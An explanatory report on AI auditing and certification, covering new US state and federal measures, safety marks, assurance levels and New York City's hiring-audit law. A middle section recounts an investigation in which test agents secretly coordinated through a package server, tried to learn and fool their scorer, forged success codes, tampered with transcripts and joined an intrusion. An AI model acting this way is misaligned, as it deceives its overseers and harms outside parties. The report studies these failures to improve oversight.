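California's SB 813 states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. Its requirements apply to auditors who choose to take part. Some coverage gives the impression that audits are now mandatory. For example, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes the framework accurately but later refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

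The law also doesn't create a safety mark. In the January version, IVOs would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer qualified. The final text doesn't mention certificates for AI systems. The state recognises the assessor, much as an accreditation body does, and must say on its website that this recognition is not an endorsement of any AI system.

The only legal reward left is one sentence, which a committee added in July. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place using a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If the Consumer Attorneys are right about what courts already do, this changes little. It is also unclear which standards count, because the commission that would have published them no longer exists. The agency must identify existing standards while it draws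 up its criteria for IVOs, so a court might use those. If CS-7 were not among them, Corrie would have to rely on the ordinary rules of evidence.

### Registered auditors, compulsory audits and promises

California's governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Illinois has gone further. The two federal efforts are a draft law and a voluntary agreement.

| Measure | Must developers have an audit? | Who may carry it out | Position in early December 2026 |
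|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | No | An IVO, if a developer wants one | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| AB 1405 (California) | No | Registered auditors only, for audits of the controls that state law requires | Law; register due by 1 January 2029 |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Yes, yearly, for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An independent third party | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 |
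| Great American AI Act (federal) | Yes, twice a year, for large frontier developers | An IVO with a federal licence | Discussion draft from June 2026 |
| White House accord | No, but six companies have promised one | An auditor that each company hires | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit from 1 January 2029 without registering. Auditors must display their registration number in advertisements, keep their evidence for ten years and tell the client what they could not examine. They may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. The final law dropped an earlier draft's ban on joining the client for 12 months after the audit. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond.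 Registration is weaker than accreditation, because auditors describe their own methods and the law doesn't require the agency to test their competence before registering them. The law probably doesn't cover Halden's test of Marlin, since a covered audit examines internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

Illinois makes the audit compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to the California Assembly committee, the auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied with the law, any material deviations, the state of the developer's internal controls, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. State officials can get the report, and the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic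 supported the bill.

The law requires developers to be audited, but a developer with a bad report can still sell its models. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties for violations of the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, those sums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue, so it may worry more about damage to its reputation. Like a management-system audit, the yearly audit can confirm that a developer followed its own safety framework even if the framework was too weak.

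The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), addresses that weakness by having IVOs assess whether a developer's framework is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it. IVOs would see unredacted records and send their results to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the testing centre now called CAISSI), which could refer problems to the Attorney General and revoke an IVO's licence. The concerns about political pressure on the centre's findings would therefore extend to its power over private assessors.

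The draft's prospects look poor. Duball reported on 30 September that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The administration instead reached a four-point agreement on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent committee of each board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

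The original text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they also aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors will therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards they are to check. The agreement sets no date for the audits themselves, so a company could hire an auditor on time and still have no report years later.

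Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". That is accurate of the agreement itself, but consumer law might still apply to a company that advertised its promise to customers and then broke it. The FTC would normally handle such a case, but Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

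### Who writes the standard

All these audits need a standard to measure against, and the drafts of SB 813 show how hard it is to agree on who should write it. TechNet wanted California to use established bodies such as ISO. The Chamber of Commerce also favoured these bodies, noting that they bring together thousands of experts in specialised committees over many years. The academics who supported the 2025 bill saw slow standard-setting as the main problem, because nobody can predict what AI will be able to do or when. California's final law combines the two approaches by having the agency consider existing standards and convene working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

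In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework alongside Amodei's essay, asking government to develop standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. Public money or a common fund would keep evaluators financially independent of developers. Each evaluator would publish a review of a developer's risk report and say whether it disagreed with the main conclusions. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns freely.

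An industry body could write standards faster than a government and with better knowledge of the systems, but its members would gain from weak standards. This matters more if a mark protects its holder from liability, because the companies that write the standard then also decide how much care the law can require of them. If the mark is only evidence, a court can disregard a weak standard.

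## Marks compared with inspection and audit

Most safety marks summarize an audit or another assessment. Suppose Halden's report on Marlin runs to 60 pages and describes a near miss that its staff argued about and a part of the system that Corrie wouldn't open. The certificate reduces this to five fields and a pass. A retailer who reads only the certificate saves an afternoon but doesn't learn about the near miss.

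Computed marks, such as a test score signed by an enclave, replace part of an assessment, but someone still has to choose the test and look for dangers it doesn't cover. Marks therefore can't eliminate the need for inspection and audit, though an individual retailer may be able to rely on the mark instead of reading Halden's report or examining Marlin.

### Eight points of comparison

| | Checking a mark | Inspecting the product yourself | Third-party audit |
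|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for each reader | Moderate, and every buyer pays again | High, but buyers can share it |
| Depth of access | The certificate only | Whatever the seller agrees to open | From a public interface to internal records and staff |
| Finding the unexpected | Poor | Good, with a skilled inspector | Good, if auditors may follow up what they find |
| Repeatability | High for a fixed test, except near the limit | Low | Depends on how clear the criteria are |
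| Comparability | High between holders of the same mark | Low | Low while every contract is different |
| Confidentiality | Reveals very little | Shows secrets to every buyer | Shows secrets to a few people under contract |
| Speed | Minutes | Days | Weeks to years |
| Freshness | As good as the issuer's register | Accurate on the day | Accurate on the day, unless monitoring continues |

CS-7 counts leaks in scripted conversations. An engineer inspecting Marlin might notice that a failed refund produces an error message containing the previous customer's address, a leak that none of the scripts test for. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its computers. Good testers look for failures that nobody has listed, and they combine small weaknesses that seem harmless on their own.

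Inspections are hard to repeat because the findings depend on the inspector. A fixed test is usually more repeatable. If Marlin leaks once in 2,000 attempts, two laboratories that each run CS-7 on the same copy will reach different verdicts about 8% of the time. If it leaks once in 1,000, which is exactly the limit, they will disagree 47% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake.

Two marks are easy to compare if they are based on the same requirement. Audit reports are harder to compare. Outside assessments of leading AI companies usually take place under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, so the reports may cover different risks, and the assessors may have had different levels of access. The White House accord, in which six companies promised outside audits, does not solve this problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may carry out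 the assessments or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and could gain from stricter rules.

An inspection exposes more of the seller's secrets than a mark does. If 26 retailers each examined Marlin's database permissions, Corrie would have to trust 26 outsiders with a description of its defences. With a shared audit, it has to trust only Halden. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean team" from company mergers, a group that reads confidential documents but takes no part in decisions the documents could influence.

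A retailer can check a mark in minutes, but Corrie first had to wait for the assessment behind it. How long the result stays accurate depends on what the assessor examined. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, reviewing others after each major release or incident, and monitoring the behaviour of public systems continuously. Some certifiers are moving in this direction. Desai describes a new American service that examines a company's controls and certifies its AI agents, with new tests every quarter.

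### When a shared audit is cheaper

Suppose inspecting Marlin costs each retailer $20,000, one thorough audit costs $500,000, and checking the resulting mark takes each retailer $100 of staff time. Separate inspections by *n* retailers cost $20,000 × *n* in total, while the shared audit and mark checks cost $500,000 + $100 × *n*. The totals are equal at about 25.1 retailers, so the mark is cheaper for 26 or more.

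| Retailers | Separate inspections | One audit and a mark |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200,000 | $501,000 |
| 26 | $520,000 | $502,600 |
| 100 | $2 million | $510,000 |
| 1,000 | $20 million | $600,000 |

The more an audit costs, the more buyers must share it for the mark to be cheaper. If the audit costs $1 million, the mark is cheaper with 51 or more retailers. Frequent updates to Marlin don't change these numbers if Halden and the retailers must all repeat their work after each update.

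The saving comes with a new risk, because one wrong verdict misleads every retailer. Suppose Marlin is unsafe, and an ordinary inspection has a 20% chance of missing the fault, while the more thorough audit has a 5% chance. If 100 retailers inspect separately, about 20 will miss the fault, but the other 80 can warn them. If they share the audit, the average number misled falls to five, but there is a 95% chance that none are misled and a 5% chance that all 100 are, with no retailer knowing enough to warn the others.

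A few retailers can reduce the risk by inspecting Marlin anyway. If five do, the total cost rises to $610,000, still less than a third of the cost of 100 inspections. The chance that the audit and all five inspections miss the fault is about 1 in 62,500, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But if all six assessors try the same well-known tricks, they will probably all miss the same new one.

### Four levels of assurance

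A developer could also publish everything it knows and let outsiders judge. Brundage and colleagues think companies should publish more than they do now, but they give three reasons why publication would not be enough. Some details have to stay secret, for example because they would help attackers get around a safeguard. Many others mean little to non-experts. And companies that check their own work have a poor record in other industries. The paper's examples include the Boeing 737 MAX, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns and regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

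The paper's alternative is to give auditors access to confidential information and have them report which of its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) they reached. The cost estimates in the table are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a system through a programming interface, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
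| AAL-2 | Months; internal safety arguments, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; all models, training data and safety decisions | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
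| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors might report that they found no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, they might report that they repeated the company's own tests and got the same results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a professional interest in this recommendation.

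Deep access to one system can still give a misleading picture of the company. The paper describes four ways this can happen:

- The auditors examine the best-known product, while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test.
- Each part is safe alone but dangerous in combination, as when an agent links many harmless steps into a harmful one.
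- The public product has strong security, but thieves can reach the model's weights through a poorly protected research server.

Product marks are open to all four errors because each covers one product and gives no information about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Such an audit is slower and more expensive, and its conclusions are harder to fit on a certificate.

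### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

The clearest recent example of a close examination followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later let three outsiders investigate at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings. They were answering questions about an event and did not measure OpenAI against set criteria, so their work was closer to an inspection than an audit.

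About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart found one another through a server that stores software packages. They used it as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. In the test, they had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software, but the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the message board.

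Agents also tampered with the evidence in about 7% of the transcripts, making the record show a different command or result from the real one. Every case the investigators noticed was a small trial, but they could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect.

More access changed what the investigators understood. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It invited the team back twice. By the third visit, the team had nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for agents that used the message board. To test whether these were enough, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find which agents had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity. Until the third visit, they had also thought that "PHASEONE" in the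 messages meant a stage of a project, when it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

The inquiry had serious limits, most of which OpenAI set. It covered seven agreed questions, one added at OpenAI's request, and nearly all the data came from a single week. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intruders got into its systems or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They depended on OpenAI for the data and couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

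There was so much data that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts had lied, but weren't confident that they would have caught it.

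OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in free computing credits for this analysis, and METR and Redwood took no other payment. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) drew attention to this arrangement as California was setting up its own system of independent assessors. The credits were worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost, and a different investigator would have had to find that money.

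Readers disagreed about how independent the investigation was. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that an inquiry can't be independent if the company can edit the report and refuse access next time. Another thought the inquiry too limited but much better than having only OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. The Gujarat experiment gives reason to take such pressure seriously even when investigators are honest.

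### Whether a mark could have revealed it

No mark discussed so far would have revealed what the investigators found. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype, so marks for products would have missed it. OpenAI's management-system certificate might have covered the tests, but an auditor who samples records once a year would probably not have examined this server in the few days that mattered.

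A computed mark could even have certified a false result. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the secret codes that prove success in the test. They expected the scorer to check how they had got the codes, so they didn't rely on them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not built in that check, so the agents could have passed impossible tasks. Secure hardware could then have put genuine signatures on meaningless scores. However, an enclave that ran each agent alone, without the shared server, would have closed this route between the agents.

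Someone could have designed a mark for the isolation. A program might try every hour to send a message from one test environment to another, or to the internet, and publish a signed record of whether it succeeded. But the designer would have had to think of testing the package server, which was there to deliver software, not messages. Now that the inquiry has described this route, a standard can require companies to test for it. Deep examinations can thus supply the requirements for later marks, which can confirm with little effort, at many companies, that a known weakness is closed.

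### How audits fail

The quality of an audit depends on how much access the auditor has. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access to AI systems as ordinary users. An auditor who can only type into Marlin's chat window may find leaks, but won't discover that Corrie keeps every conversation on an unprotected server. An auditor with only this kind of access couldn't have found OpenAI's research model either. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

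The paper also found no generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that were detailed enough to use. Without such criteria, auditors can choose ones that suit the client, and readers can assume that the audit covered whatever worries them. Financial auditors call this misunderstanding the "expectations gap". The public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less. Desai warns that customers might likewise mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system.

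New York City shows what can happen when the law requires audits but officials don't check them well. Under Local Law 144, employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, according to its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

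An early study, *Null Compliance* (2024), describes New York City's AI hiring law as the world's first to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. It notes that the audits measure only one kind of bias, unequal outcomes by race and gender. The auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. A briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), lists duties to have the audit done, publish a summary and notify candidates, but no duty to reach a particular result.

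The law also leaves employers room to decide that it doesn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement. A job applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, uses one the law doesn't cover or is breaking the law.

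In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. According to DLA Piper, the city had not followed its own review procedure or consulted its technology office. The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but when the state's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

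The department accepted most of the recommendations and now has more money and staff. Another law firm, WilmerHale, expects tougher enforcement under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official who has run the department for ten months. Its briefing, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), also lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities.

Better enforcement won't help much if the audit measures the wrong thing. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study showing that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Averaging across jobs could hide the discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool ranks 100 applicants from each of two ethnic groups for sales jobs, and another 100 from each for technical jobs. It selects 60 people from the first group and 40 from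 the second for sales, and the reverse for technical work. The overall selection rate is the same for both groups, at 100 of 200 applicants, but within each kind of job, one group is only two-thirds as likely to be selected as the other.

A mark could have helped with part of New York's problem. If every audited tool had an entry in a public register, with the auditor's name, the date and the jobs covered, applicants could look up a tool in minutes and officials could see which audits were out of date. The register would still omit employers who wrongly thought the law didn't apply to them, and it wouldn't improve a weak audit.

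### Substitute, summary or filter

Some people who rely on marks treat them as a substitute for an audit, like a retailer who checks the seal and looks no further. Others treat a mark as a summary, useful because it leads to a longer report. Brundage and colleagues are close to this second view, since they want outsiders to get at least a shortened version of each audit report.

Marks can also be used to select products for a full audit. Suppose 20 of 1,000 products are unsafe, and a $5,000 test fails 90% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. If a full audit costs $500,000, testing every product and auditing only the 116 that fail costs $63 million, compared with $500 million for auditing all 1,000. But two unsafe products pass the test, and their marks make further scrutiny less likely. Auditing a random 5% of the products that passed would add about $22 million and have only a 10%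 chance of catching at least one of the two. The main benefit of these random audits would be to deter developers from preparing only for the cheap test.

A mark could be based on checks made after an AI system goes on sale, instead of a test beforehand. METR has proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the most serious cases in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers do this work or at least review it. A public mark could then show whether a company keeps these records and has had its worst incidents examined.

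The best use of a mark depends largely on whether anyone can list the serious failures in advance. For example, a chatbot that tells shoppers about opening hours and parking might earn $180,000 a year from 300 shops paying $50 a month, so a $500,000 audit would put its maker out of business. The likely failures are few, familiar and cheap to correct, and a shop can notice a wrong closing time. A mark from a fixed test is therefore a reasonable substitute for the audit. Without an audit, there would be no long report for a mark to summarize, and a simple filter is enough, such as a rule that repeated complaints reopen the assessment. The answer changes if the maker connects the chatbot to customers' accounts.

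Experts can list most of the important failures of a medical system, such as software that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, but how often each one occurs varies between hospitals. Suppose an audit found that the software missed 5% of cases in adults. A children's hospital that treated the mark as a substitute for an audit would be relying on a result that doesn't apply to its patients. The mark would work well as a summary of the audit if it stated the error rate and which patients and scanners were tested, because hospitals employ people who can read such details and test the software on their own records.

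A filter would help the hospital notice later changes, though with some delay. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 cases of pneumonia a year, and a new scanner raises the share that the software misses from 5% to 10%. Suppose also that nine missed cases in a month trigger an audit. At the old rate, that many would seldom occur by chance. At the new rate, it would take about two months on average to trigger the audit, and by then the software would have missed about nine more patients than it would have at the old rate. This estimate assumes that doctors discover the missed cases promptly.

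Frontier models are the hardest case for replacing inspection or audit with a mark. Nobody can list everything such a model might do, the worst harm may fall on people who never bought it, and the riskiest version may be one the company has not released. The cost argument for relying on a mark alone is also weak, since a $1 million audit of a company with 100 million customers comes to one cent per customer.

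A mark for a frontier developer could be useful to insurers and business customers if it showed the assurance level and whether the audit covered internal models. "AAL-1, public products only" would offer modest assurance, but readers would know that the auditors had not examined internal models. Auditing only when a filter picks up signs of trouble is riskier, because the first sign might be the disaster itself, and warnings may not reach the people who need them, as happened at OpenAI before the break-in. Frontier developers therefore need scheduled audits as well as audits triggered by incidents.
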